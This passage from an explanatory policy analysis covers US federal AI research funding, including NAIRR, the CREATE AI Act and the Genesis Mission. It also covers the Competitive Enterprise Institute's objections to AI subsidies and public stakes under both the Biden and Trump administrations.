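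NAIRR was a much smaller request, and it met the same resistance. Its supporters made a last attempt that month to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would have established it in law. Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools* reported that the bill had backing from both parties but that some conservatives worried about the cost of the computing power. MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act* (2025) reported that when House members reintroduced the bill the next year, they had changed it so that NAIRR would run on donations from agencies and industry and need no new federal money. A congressional task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. By fiscal 2026 NAIRR was getting about $30 million a year, seven per cent of the recommended annual amount.

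CSIS put non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, a year for which the NSCAI had proposed $16 billion, and doubted that the original target was still feasible. DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan reported in June 2026 that federal AI research funding had levelled out at around $3.3 billion over four years. They still considered $32 billion "a worthy goal", although the government was spending about a tenth of that in 2026, the year the NSCAI had wanted to reach it.

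The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Led by the Energy Department, it uses AI and federal scientific data to speed up research. In July 2026 agencies committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That total is not an annual budget, and some of it may overlap with existing research spending. Even if agencies spent all of it in one year on top of the usual $3.3 billion, they would reach only about a quarter of the senators' target.

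The White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that same month that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Energy Department announced another $159 million in project awards in October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By late November, Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, had been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

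### CEI on Republican industrial policy

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which tested whether CEI would criticise federal spending less when its political allies were responsible for it. The plan promised to reduce regulation, speed up permits for power and data centres, and oppose state AI laws, but it also offered federal support for AI exports.

CEI published reactions from four of its staff the same day. Melugin called the plan "a mixed bag". She liked its stance on state regulation but said it placed "too much faith in what can be predicted and funded efficiently". She had raised similar doubts about officials' foresight in 2023, when discussing licensing. Ryan Young, an economist, objected to subsidies through the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods. He argued that companies might find it more profitable to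 court such agencies than to improve their technology. Paige Lambermont, who works on energy, wanted easier permits for every industry, not just AI.

In CEI's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, Crews praised the deregulation but attacked the spending at greater length. He criticised a directive for the Energy Department to build AI infrastructure on government sites, pointing out that Republicans had until recently wanted to abolish that department. He asked for a national pause on subsidies and a ban on public-private partnerships in AI, much as he had under Biden.

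The closest comparison with the 2024 roadmap is the 391-page draft AI bill published in March 2026 by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had criticised the secrecy of the first forum. It included NSF grants, testbeds, "grand challenges" and a permanent home for NAIRR, all of which have close counterparts in the roadmap. In CEI's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, Crews objected to these expanded federal roles and wrote that Trump and Biden were "on converging tracks". Two years earlier, CEI had listed the bipartisan roadmap's similar proposals without comment. The most likely reason for the change is that the two CEI pieces had different authors, since Crews had opposed such funding before either the roadmap or the bill appeared.

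Crews (2026) gave his fullest account that June in *Welcome to the Machine*, a reply to OpenAI's call for a "new industrial policy" with research funding, worker training and targeted regulation. He argued that the greater danger was "misalignment by design", his term for the deliberate merging of government power with private business. In his view, research subsidies and partnerships tend to favour a handful of dominant firms, which is close to AI Now's complaint. He also warned that researchers with unpopular views could be shut out of subsidised laboratories, and that a later administration could use the same funding to enforce its politics.

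His examples were a $42 billion broadband programme and the Trump administration's decision to take an equity stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Intel stake is good evidence that federal support for an industry can end in federal ownership. Neither example shows much about grants for basic research, where the government usually pays for published results and owns no part of a company.

Crews went on to criticise Trump by name. The president had spoken favourably of the public becoming "a partner" in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the largest ones. In CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, Crews called equity stakes worse than "mere" industrial policy and said readers could forget Trump's deregulatory agenda "where the frontier actually matters". R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*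 raised a related objection to a planned 5 per cent holding, adding that AI companies still lose money and might expect a bailout from a government that owned part of them.

CEI has made much the same objections to both parties' spending, but its language has been more partisan. The subtitle of *Welcome to the Machine* calls schemes to control AI "progressive tools", although some are Republican, and Crews often describes the danger of Trump's policies as what a future progressive president might do with them.

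He is not known to have answered the argument from spillovers. In his article on the Action Plan, he called his alternatives, including privatisation, freer capital markets and an end to subsidies, "cost-free". They would cost the Treasury little, but they would not fund research whose benefits go mostly to people other than the investor.
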